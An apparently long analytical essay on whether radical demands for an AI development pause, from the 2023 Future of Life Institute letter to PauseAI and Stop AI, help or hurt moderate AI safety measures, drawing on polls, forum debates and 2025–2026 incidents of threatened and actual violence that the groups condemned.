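# Pause campaigners on radical flank effects and moderate AI safety messages

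## The 2023 open letter and the idea of a radical flank

Campaigners for a pause in AI development often say that their demand makes milder safety measures easier to win. If a group demands a halt to the training of more powerful AI models, a politician's proposal for mandatory safety testing, which might have sounded drastic on its own, looks reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The demand can also have a negative radical flank effect, in which voters lump the testing proposal together with the halt and turn against both.

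The first widely noticed demand for a pause came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 whose cofounders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2023) described the institute as one of the most vocal organisations calling for more regulation of AI. Two protest organisations have since taken the demand further. PauseAI Global, an international federation that grew from a group Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a worldwide pause with no end date. PauseAI US is a separate American organisation led by Holly Elmore. All three organisations play what activists call the outside game, putting pressure on companies and governments through the public. People who work for change from within a lab or a ministry play the inside game, and they mostly seek moderate measures such as testing, licensing,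 liability and voluntary company commitments.

### Flanks, demands and tactics

In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman described revolutionary women's groups as a "radical flank" beside which other feminists could appear respectable. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in writing about the American civil rights movement. In a 1988 book he disputed the common view that militant Black activists had set the mainstream organisations back, relying mainly on funding data. According to Morgan's (1990) review of the book, titled *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Haines ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical and tracked their outside income from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' income rose from 1957, and after 1965 the income of the most radical groups generally fell. Haines also pointed out that the Civil Rights Act and the Voting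 Rights Act met old demands of the moderates and passed during a racial crisis. Morgan was not fully persuaded, since 46% of the income figures were either estimates or missing.

Radical flanks can help or hurt moderates, and Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, connect these two outcomes to older ideas in psychology. In a contrast effect, the extreme case becomes the standard of comparison, so the moderate looks milder. In an assimilation effect, dislike of the extreme case spreads to the groups associated with it. Radicals can also help in ways that depend less on impressions. For example, authorities facing a crisis may make concessions to moderates to get rid of the radicals. Moderates can also benefit by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite research on the Texas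 women's movement, where moderate factions gained a hearing with political elites this way.

"Radical" can describe what a group wants or how it tries to get it. Simpson and his coauthors varied the two separately in an experiment on animal rights. Some participants read about a group that wanted to end all human consumption of animals, others about one that wanted better conditions on farms. Each group was described as either holding marches and teach-ins or blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood. From this experiment and a second one on the climate movement, they concluded that radical tactics raised support for a separate, moderate group, but a radical agenda did not.

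This matters for AI because the institute's letter and the PauseAI organisations combine a radical demand with lawful tactics. Stop AI, an American group that uses civil disobedience against AI companies, is radical in both its demand and its tactics. If the finding carries over from animal rights and climate, a radical demand pursued through lawful tactics is less likely to produce a flank effect. This combination has also been studied less. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a flank may differ from the moderates in its methods, its political demands, or its beliefs, wording and openness to compromise, but they varied only the methods in both of their experiments.

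Pause campaigners also speak of the Overton window, the range of positions a person can hold in public at a given time without seeming extreme. The idea comes from Joe Overton of the Mackinac Center, an American think tank. Prospective donors wondered why they should fund an organisation that had no power to pass laws, and Overton answered that politicians can pass only ideas within a narrow range, which he called "the window of political possibilities". The Mackinac Center adds that the window can shift, expand or contract over time, and campaigners hope to shift it.

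### The letter of 22 March 2023

The central demand of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was that all AI labs pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and labs could go on making existing systems safer and more accurate. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check.

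After this comes a list of measures that many people in the debate would call moderate:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
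- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the early signatories. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits.

The radical demand and the moderate requests appeared in one document, under the same signatures. This fits the flank model awkwardly, because the studies above involve two groups, and the public can turn from one to the other. An official who disliked the pause but liked the auditing had no separate moderate group in the letter to side with. The institute's approach looks more like opening a negotiation with a high demand, which may also work, though for different reasons.

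### Permission to speak

No lab paused. Six months after the letter, Tegmark said in an interview that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said many people were anxious about AI but afraid to say so in case others branded them "Luddite scaremongers", and his key goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Musk had also said in June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

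Both men were speaking after the pause had failed to happen. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published in the letter's first days, on 31 March, describes the "central hope" as a pause in which the racing companies would coordinate on safety. It adds that the proposal could also help channel political will towards the other measures. Tegmark's account may well be accurate, since the institute could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but the emphasis in the FAQs is different.

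The effect Tegmark described was permission to speak, since the letter's famous signatories showed people who were already worried that they had company. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly credited the letter with helping to normalise the expression of deep fears about AI. A radical flank effect is different, though "shifting the Overton window" can describe both. A letter is better at giving permission when its signatories are respectable and it seems less extreme. A flank effect depends on contrast, so the pause has to keep seeming extreme, at least to whoever decides on the milder measure. If the letter gave permission, more people should voice the fear, and support for a pause should hold up or grow. If it worked as a flank, testing and licensing should gain support among people who reject the pause.

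Tegmark did not make the flank claim in that interview. He wanted an AI regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, checks on the buyers of large quantities of chips, and clearer liability law. He said safety standards of this kind would bring about a pause, because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. This reverses the order in the flank argument, where the demand for a pause helps to win the standards.

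### The events that followed

Tegmark cited the sequence of events as a sign of success. Senators began holding hearings, he said, and politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking questions about AI. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), which the institute's executive director wrote for the first anniversary, adds to the list. Company leaders had acknowledged the risks in interviews, Senate hearings and joint statements. The best known of these statements is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. In it, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined researchers in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In October President Biden signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government. In November, at the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, 28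 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act.

The letter came at the start of an impressive year for technology policy, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months earlier and GPT-4 in the same month. A senator who had tried either one had a reason to hold a hearing even without the letter. The European Commission had proposed the EU Act in April 2021, well before the letter, and the institute's FAQ listed the Act among the initiatives the institute had already supported. The institute noted on the same page that company leaders had by then acknowledged the risks and called for regulation. The letter even quoted OpenAI on the possible need for independent review before training future systems. At least one moderate ask therefore had support inside the industry before anyone published a demand for a pause.

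The letter may still have brought some of these events forward or changed what people said at them. Crediting it with more would require officials who cite it as a reason for acting, or a comparison with a place where it made no news. The institute did report one direct but modest result, that UNESCO had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. The Center for AI Safety's statement may be the most interesting item on the list. It fits the permission claim better than the flank claim, because the signers voiced an extreme fear and proposed no measure, moderate or otherwise.

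Aguirre credited the letter with sparking a global debate, but also wrote that it represented a concern that was already widespread and growing. He applauded the order, the summit and the Act, but said that companies had if anything sped up, that they still faced almost no liability, and that the measures in the letter were more urgent than ever. He had earlier dismissed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained from technology companies in 2023 as "not nearly up to the task". Someone who wanted only moderate measures could more easily call that year a success than Aguirre could.

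The negative claim also had an early version. Reid Hoffman, cofounder of the AI company Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need, and that the letter "hurts the cause". Hoffman had a commercial interest in AI development continuing, and the harm he described would fall first on the letter's authors. It would become a negative flank effect only if developers also became less receptive to other people's milder proposals, and he gave no example of that.

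### The polls of April 2023

The first polls suggest that the public did not see the demand as very extreme. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, mentioning the technology leaders who had signed the letter and the "profound risks" they feared. 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. After critics objected to how the survey was set up, YouGov ran a second one on 7–11 April, with 1,000 adult citizens randomly divided among three wordings. With no arguments on either side, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, the figures were 61% and 19%, and with an added sentence giving the critics' side, they were 60% and 20%. Only about a third of the sample saw each wording, so each figure has a margin of error of more than five points and the differences between the wordings mean little.

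Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll later in April with 2,444 adults. Its researchers wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where YouGov had said more than 1,000, and they included the opposing view of other technology leaders. In their poll, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. (They quote YouGov's range of support as 58 to 61%, but YouGov's own lowest figure was one point lower.) A firmer proposal, a legally enforced pause, had similar results in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, with 49% in support and 25% opposed. AI Impacts lists that poll in its collection of polls on the subject.

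A demand with majority or near-majority public support is an odd candidate for a radical flank. The demand was radical among companies and policy specialists, so if a contrast effect occurred, it was probably in those groups, which pollsters were not surveying. The milder measures were already popular before the letter appeared. A Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022 found 82% in favour of government regulation of AI.

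Two polls taken before and after the letter are weak evidence of its effect on public opinion. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 55% said yes. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question in April, and 70% said yes. But the polls also differed on whether AI will do more good than harm: 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, against 48% of Rethink's. Opinion of AI is unlikely to have improved that much in three months while demand for regulation grew. The samples and wordings were different, which could account for much of both gaps.

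In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that the pause had polled so well after the letter that she asked AI safety experts in Berkeley about it when she began organising PauseAI US. They told her that a pause was all but impossible and that, despite the polls, the public did not find the issue salient. The Rethink Priorities survey gave their second point some support at the time, with 72% of adults saying they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

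## The case for a visible flank and the objections to it, 2023 to 2025

Elmore made the fullest early case for a flank in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, published in September 2023. She wrote it for a debate about a pause on the Effective Altruism Forum, the website of a movement that studies how to do the most good and has supplied many AI safety researchers. Most of the field sought influence from the inside rather than through public campaigns. Elmore thought this was because few outsiders took the danger seriously before ChatGPT, so there was hardly a public to campaign among. Now that there was, she thought the field was using only half of the methods open to it.

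Elmore wanted an indefinite global pause, but she also listed ways that demanding one could help even if it never happened. Her list mixes at least four distinct mechanisms, and one could fail while another succeeded.

### What the demand was supposed to do

The most familiar argument for a visible flank is contrast. Elmore wrote that advocating the most ambitious position moves the Overton window and makes inside-game measures "seem more moderate and less controversial". Most of the public already liked the idea of a pause, so the contrast would have to work on specialists and officials. Elmore did sketch the window inside the AI safety community, where public campaigning was unusual.

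Leverage works directly on companies. Elmore saw little reason for an AI company to accept voluntary commitments in 2023, but a company facing a suspicious public might sign a safety pledge to repair its image. Her example was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and depended on the companies for access. With enough outside pressure, she wrote, companies "might be begging ARC to evaluate their work". This can happen even if nobody finds the tests moderate, as long as the company fears something worse. Leverage therefore needs a believable threat, and a pause is a weak threat if everyone in government considers it impossible.

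Discussions usually started from the status quo, in which companies were racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that could match humans at most mental work). Elmore also wanted to change this, so that people started from a world in which nobody builds it. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. Someone who already counts on next year's models will feel a licensing delay as a loss, while someone who starts from no AGI will see each approved model as a gain. Elmore expected the change to make it harder for opponents to call safety advocates Luddites. But Leicht still used the label in the opening paragraph of *Press Play To Continue*, a 2026 attack on a proposed moratorium on data centre construction, to describe the moratorium's advocates.

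Her broadest aim was to shift the burden of proof "to its rightful place", so that companies would have to show that their product is safe, instead of everyone else having to show that AGI is dangerous. She argued that once voters saw AI development as risky, strict licensing and monitoring would become politically feasible. She welcomed the delay this would cause, noting that American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental impact assessment. A few extra years would be very valuable, in her view, if some experts were right that catastrophe could come within five.

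A commenter objected that societies have mostly let inventors go ahead and regulated them after seeing harm. The US Food and Drug Administration began to require proof of safety only in 1938. Others replied that people who build houses and bridges or make toys already have to show that their products are safe. The objector then said that asking each developer to prove that a particular system is safe amounts to licensing, whereas a pause is closer to asking developers to prove that AI in general can be safe. On that reading, the burden-of-proof argument by itself leads to a moderate demand, licensing. Elmore might well win a supporter for licensing with that argument, but not because licensing looked moderate beside a pause.

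### The example of animal advocacy

Elmore worked in animal advocacy before she turned to AI, and she took her main example from that movement. At its radical end is Direct Action Everywhere, whose activists might break into a factory farm at night, take some of the animals and film the conditions. The Humane League campaigns for companies to adopt better welfare standards and also holds protests. The Good Food Institute promotes alternatives to conventional meat and is friendly with the industry. It celebrated when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a clean meat start-up, while the Humane League was targeting Tyson on social media.

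According to Elmore, meat companies make voluntary commitments more readily when the alternative is worse for them. Several people had told her they wanted "a Humane League for AI" as a better alternative to public advocacy. She pointed out that the real Humane League holds protests, and that companies that ignore it may face a harsher group.

The Tyson case shows that pressure and partnership can coexist, but not that one caused the other, since a meat company has commercial reasons to invest in a possible competitor. The worst threat in the example also comes from break-ins and hidden filming, which are radical tactics, whereas an AI company that turned down a safety pledge in 2023 risked a small, lawful demonstration.

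In the comments under the essay, Elmore went further. She argued that people think they hate PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative stunts, even as they move towards its position and promptly forget they ever held another. Moderate groups commonly get the credit for a social change, she wrote, but the radical flank has determined its direction. In 2026 she suggested that people forget because they store their opinions in relative terms, such as "I'm kinder than average", and apply them to the current standard, so after a shift they believe they were always on the winning side. She remembers almost no one older than her supporting gay marriage in 2000.

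That seems plausible to me as an account of how memory works, but it makes the claim about credit very hard to check. People who cannot remember changing their minds cannot report what changed them, so a radical group with no influence would look the same as one whose influence everybody had forgotten.

Elmore thought mild tactics should come first, and she would be "thrilled and relieved" if they kept working. She thought hostile advocacy might have a place one day, but that advocates should never use violence. She expected even the blandest advocacy to shift the Overton window, because so few people had campaigned publicly about AI. If she was right, early campaigning would have worked more by giving people permission to speak, as Tegmark wanted the open letter to do, than by providing a contrast with something extreme.

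### Meindertsma on protest and lobbying

Meindertsma explained protest more simply. When host Spencer Greenberg asked for his theory of change in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (2024), he said that journalists cover protests, people share them on social media and others start talking about the subject. His answer did not include making anyone else look moderate. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, on the group's website, adds that protests bring in new members, and it doesn't mention flanks or the Overton window.

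The protests he described were tiny. Seven people attended the first, held in Brussels where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak, and Politico wrote about them. By April 2024 the largest had drawn perhaps 20 people, and journalists had ignored several of the later ones. He called protests a small part of what PauseAI does. In a forum comment he credited most of its results to "invisible volunteer lobbying", and said he had spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting. The protests helped the lobbying by attracting volunteers and by making PauseAI's name familiar to politicians, who could then infer that the person in their office represented a larger group.

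Elmore claimed that a radical group helps somebody else, whereas Meindertsma described one organisation that both protests and lobbies, with the protests helping its own lobbyists. PauseAI could succeed in the way Meindertsma described without any radical flank effect, in which case its lobbying results would not be evidence for one.

Other PauseAI writers did address the flank question, and they disagreed. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post promoting demonstrations in seven countries in October 2023, left open whether advocacy would widen the Overton window or make a pause look like "a policy pushed by extreme radicals". *Explaining the Joke*, which a PauseAI organiser published in April 2025, endorsed Elmore's argument and added that moderates get results "within the boundaries defined by extremists". The organiser also stressed that PauseAI keeps its protests legal, and described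 the group's politics as "what moderate centrism would look like in a sane society".

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes set out the position PauseAI Global had reached by 2026. They credited radical activists with stretching the Overton window but did not count PauseAI among them. They borrowed a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which a "Rebel" forces an issue onto the agenda through defiance and a "Change Agent" organises ordinary citizens. They wrote that PauseAI is a Change Agent whose protests show politicians how many voters care, and that it would lose the credibility it needs for this if it looked like a Rebel.

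### A demand meant in earnest

These campaigners ask for a pause because they want one, not as an opening bid. Elmore's first reason for demanding a pause was that the demand could lead to one. She took seriously the objection that training methods would keep improving during a pause and could produce a dangerous jump in capabilities when it ended, but she still judged a pause the best way forward. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument, by which they mean a way to prevent catastrophe, and say they would back a better one if it appeared.

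The leverage argument is weaker because pause campaigners sincerely want AGI development halted. A company that makes a concession usually hopes to end the campaign against it, but these campaigners have no reason to stop when a company agrees to outside testing. A moderate group would have to make the deal, and the company would have to believe that doing so would reduce some of the pressure.

However, a common complaint about flank strategies does not apply to people who mean what they say. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, another forum post, criticised people who stretch the window deliberately. A commenter replied that some people who said "defund the police" meant it and would have misled others by calling only for milder reforms.

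Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour ("Gabe") pressed this point much harder in October 2023. They had met many people in AI safety who reasoned that stopping AGI would be best but was infeasible, and that asking for it would damage their credibility on feasible measures, so they should be tactical about what they said. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs. They also called it bad strategy. They wrote that because so many people kept quiet about their real view, others had often told the two of them that they were a minority voice and that most of the AI safety community did not want a stop. They told anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window to realise that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

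Leahy and Gabe's argument conflicts with the case for a radical flank, though people often group the two together. A flank depends on moderates staying moderate, but Leahy and Gabe wanted the moderates who privately agreed with them to say so. A stop would then no longer look extreme, and there would be less of a flank.

One commenter replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide that they want $20. Another asked whether most people at the labs and funders favoured a stop, and worried that campaigners would treat honest disagreement as dishonesty. Both seem right to me. *We're Not Ready* shows that the first position is workable. Its author was helping to get companies to adopt safety policies short of a pause, and publicly explained their view of a pause after several people asked for it.

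Alfour (2026) later gave a different reason for bluntness in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He argued that most politicians and members of the public had never heard about the risk of extinction, while policy organisations that worried about respectability and the Overton window treated persuasion as the main obstacle.

Greenberg raised a more practical complaint with Meindertsma, that an AI founder would find the demand frustratingly vague because nobody had said when the pause would end. PauseAI said it would end when developers could build provably safe AI, but Meindertsma admitted that he could not define this exactly and wasn't convinced that anyone could build such a system. He accepted that the proposal was "a bit vague" and replied that governments can lift a pause but cannot undo superhuman AI. Elmore answered the same complaint by saying that advocates supply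 the spirit of a law and legislatures supply the letter. These are fair answers for a campaign whose main effect is to make licensing look mild, since it can do that without an implementation plan, but they are weaker for people who want governments to enact the pause.

### Reputation, tone and party politics

From April 2023 people told Elmore that protesters would discredit everyone who worked on AI safety. They said companies would stop cooperating and clumsy newcomers would upset relationships in Washington. She replied that the insiders had been newcomers about five years earlier, and that as more people formed their own views of AI, fewer would judge the whole idea by one group's behaviour. She said that animal advocates seldom voiced this fear, and that radical vegans even made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to gain access to institutions.

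Two commenters with experience of animal campaigns remembered it differently. One, David, had often heard the fear and had met people who were less open to his arguments because other vegans had yelled at them. The second had campaigned for a ban on fur farming. Neutral or even sympathetic acquaintances often began by saying they disliked "our" tactics, meaning paint on fur coats and animals let out of cages, which the commenter's organisation had never used. This first-hand account of a negative flank effect is more specific than anything Elmore offered on the other side, but it concerns unlawful tactics, which PauseAI avoids.

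Critics of PauseAI itself offered less evidence. In the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one critic complained of "juvenile stunts" that made safety advocates look less serious. When others asked for evidence, the critic offered a video of protesters chanting that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were reckless, and withdrew a claim that protesters had called executives evil. A second critic compared PauseAI to a beginner who joins a professional football team and whom the other players have to work around. A defender replied that the professionals were not trying to score. Nobody named an official who had turned against a moderate proposal because of the protests.

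Raising a related worry, a commenter asked Elmore whether Microsoft's executives would have signed the May 2023 statement, in which company leaders acknowledged a risk of extinction, if protests had started half a year earlier. She did not address the question in the thread. The open letter demanding a pause had been public for two months when the heads of the three leading labs signed the statement. That demand did not deter them, although crowds outside their offices might have.

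David supported public advocacy but worried mainly about its tone. He thought confrontation would make people tense and less interested in the truth, and could lead to retaliation. He argued that a movement can start politely and become harsher later, but that the reverse is difficult. He contrasted Martin Luther King with Malcolm X and guessed that PETA did more harm than good. Elmore agreed that politeness should come first but refused to rule out hostility, because she believed it sometimes works where nothing else does. She also wanted people to see the AI companies' own conduct as hostile and reckless. This alarmed another commenter, who thought saying so in public would already be a hostile act. David ended by granting that several positive flank effects were plausible and asking for more research. Their positions were fairly close, and they disagreed mostly about how soon politeness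 would stop being enough.

Elmore named partisanship as the biggest danger. If Donald Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", she wrote, the phrase would become useless overnight, and his opponents would lump anyone who wanted regulation in with him. She proposed a broad coalition as the remedy, and thought AI would become a partisan issue whatever campaigners did. A commenter called this treatment cursory, arguing that politicisation comes in degrees and that some forms leave more room for sensible policy than others. The AI lab researcher who wrote *Aim for conditional pauses*, an anonymous post in the same debate, had looked for arguments that controversy was inevitable and found "just raw assertions". The researcher added that governments can sometimes act more easily on matters the public is not watching. Elmore's reply covers the risk that AI becomes partisan anyway, but not the chance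 that campaigning makes it happen sooner or in a worse form.

### Softer demands and small wins

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, recommended softer demands. Clare observed that people who oppose new housing near their homes rarely say so, and instead call themselves advocates of affordable housing or defenders of the environment, which few people can argue with. The corresponding demand for AI would be that a company must not release a very large model it cannot prove safe. One comment on Clare's post pointed to Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and, in the commenter's view, brought the milder target of 2050 into the mainstream. Another suggested that PauseAI could likewise serve as an "outrider" at the extreme. A third objected that an indefinite pause was "a very moderate, centrist position". Supporters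 can believe that a pause is both an extreme demand and a moderate one if they have different audiences in mind, but they cannot make both arguments to the same official.

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, made the most careful case against a radical flank in a 2024 forum post. He thought the Overton window was a misleading metaphor because it hides the risk that trying to widen the range of acceptable policies will narrow it. He preferred the image of a ratchet, in which a small win is good in itself, hard to reverse, and a step toward the ideal policy. He argued that a radical proposal can taint its allies, since busy policymakers judge ideas quickly by whether the people behind them seem credible. He cited the American farm lobby, which stays on good terms with everybody and receives enormous subsidies every year. In AI, he pointed to the reporting rules in Biden's executive order,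 which gave a government office the authority to collect information about advanced models. Later governments could expand that authority without having to create it.

One commenter with long experience of Washington replied that Congress now passes few bills, and that these tend to be either very large or packages of many small items, which favours big requests. Another had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. They complained about people who were uninformed or had nothing concrete to ask for, and none mentioned radical ideas. Levin answered that the more radical a proposal is, the better its advocate has to explain it. President Trump's revocation of the executive order in January 2025 has since weakened Levin's own example, because it showed that small wins can also be reversed.

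Levin also reported seeing both flank effects. In a 2023 article for TIME, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had accepted air strikes on data centres as a last resort for enforcing a ban. Levin regularly heard people bring up "bombing datacenters". Sometimes this seemed to make a milder idea sound more reasonable, and sometimes people used it as proof that those worried about AI want crazy things and should be ignored. He said he had no systematic evidence on which effect was larger, and asked others for some.

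*Aim for conditional pauses* raised a problem that would remain even if a campaign succeeded. Its author favoured a pause that takes effect when tests show a model to be dangerous, and opposed building public pressure for any pause. Under such pressure, the author argued, companies would do safety work that looks good. In the extreme case, compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams, whose best work is technical and hard to explain. Elmore had listed companies' concern for their public image as an advantage, so both expected companies to respond but disagreed about whether the response would be worth having. The author conceded that pairing a "bad cop" with a "good cop" had worked for other causes, but only where the right policy was fairly clear. The main reply under the post was about the timing of a pause and did not address this point. Elmore's leverage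 argument needs an answer to it, and the natural answer is that moderates must be ready with specific demands that a public relations department cannot pretend to meet.

The last objection comes from Lermen, who thinks moderates are the problem. The 2025 post *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes the flank strategy in reverse, where someone can push one of two competing positions out of the Overton window by inventing a new middle. Lermen imagines explorers in a cave where stones have begun to fall. Some want to go deeper and others want to leave at once. Moderates then propose going deeper with helmets on, which makes leaving the extreme view. When a large rock falls, which would be a good moment to turn back, the moderates use it to persuade the reckless explorers to wear helmets.

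Lermen gave no real example, but two years earlier Leahy and Gabe had described one. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company promises to hold back a model whose dangers its safeguards cannot handle. ARC presented these policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. According to Leahy and Gabe, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei used such a policy to cast a moratorium as the most extreme option. To a supporter of these policies, that is a positive flank effect, because the demand for a moratorium made the policies look moderate by comparison, but Leahy and Gabe counted the same events as a defeat.

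## Disputes over tactics, violence and moderates, 2025 to 2026

In 2023, moderates feared that being associated with protesters would discredit them. By the end of 2025, PauseAI had the same fear about activists more radical than itself. Elmore, meanwhile, was turning against many of the insiders whose work she had once hoped her protests would help.

### Stop AI

Two people who had been active in PauseAI founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, and PauseAI does not let its members break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In a forum comment, Elmore said they wanted to do "illegal things and disruptive stunts" and complained that they had more or less stolen PauseAI's name.

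UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's approach to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. On its website, Stop AI argues that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly once enough people cooperate. Its members have protested at OpenAI, and one founder went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025, a member of the group's defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

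Other activists also found PauseAI's protests too tame. A small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that activists put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying". In March 2026 Trazzi organised the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco. Stop AI took part and Elmore gave a speech, despite the split between the two groups.

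### The lockdown and the firebomb attack

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a former leading member of Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in an internal dispute, during which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence, and Stop AI, which has since changed its leadership, says it has always been nonviolent.

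Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to shatter the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. According to PauseAI, the suspect had joined its public Discord chat server two years earlier and had posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore later said that the server's moderators had warned him and that he never completed the steps for joining. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

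PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Elmore had been on her way to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters asked her about a man who, she said, had little to do with her group, so PauseAI now faced the same problem as the moderates who had worried about being associated with it.

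Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, blamed apocalyptic rhetoric, which she told Goldman can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". If she is right, PauseAI could radicalise people even while staying within the law. Her argument would also apply to moderates who warn of extinction, and to the heads of the three labs who signed the 2023 statement. Elmore answered that accusing campaigners of directing violence could inspire violence against them in the same way.

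Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with violent ones. He thought ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment and, among a few people, extreme behaviour. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Campaigns may well alarm some people into violence and keep others away from it, and two incidents are too few to tell which happens more often.

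Moderate organisations were already guarding against this kind of association. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He later said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down.

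### PauseAI Global and the four roles

In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes explained where PauseAI Global stood in relation to more radical groups. In the scheme they took from Bill Moyer, the change agent and the rebel are two of four roles. A lasting movement needs people in all four at once, and tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the rest:

- Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes include science communicators here, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
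- Change agents, among whom PauseAI counts itself, organise those citizens.
- Reformers work through institutions, briefing politicians and drafting policy. The examples are ControlAI, a campaign group, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded.
- Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.

Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme "a practitioner's heuristic, not a law", but they think the roles depend on each other. They expect most readers to see PauseAI as a rebel because it holds protests, but they decline the role. They write, "We will not ally with actors whom we expect to foster violence", and they also rule out allies whose tactics would undermine PauseAI's longer-term objectives. They think an association with violence would be reversible if PauseAI acted fast and catastrophic if it did not, so they promise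 to publicly disown any group that advocates violence.

A group can value a radical flank and still refuse to ally with it. A contrast effect depends on an audience seeing two groups as different, and a public refusal makes the difference clearer. The refusal fits less well with Moyer's scheme, because da Rui and Fournes say the four roles should ideally coordinate. They also leave unclear which radicals they mean. They credit "radical activists" with stretching the Overton window, but they describe the rebels in AI as groups that build on general anti-AI sentiment, and they are wary of that scene's "inflammatory and occasionally violence-infused ethos". A nonviolent group that breaks the law, such as Stop AI, meets the first part of the rule but could fail the second.

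Distancing also works only if outsiders notice it. A commenter under the post argued that whatever PauseAI or PauseAI US does will reflect on the other, and that disclaimers would not prevent this without a change of name. After the firebombing, Goldman introduced PauseAI and Stop AI as "two anti-AI groups with similar names", but then explained the difference.

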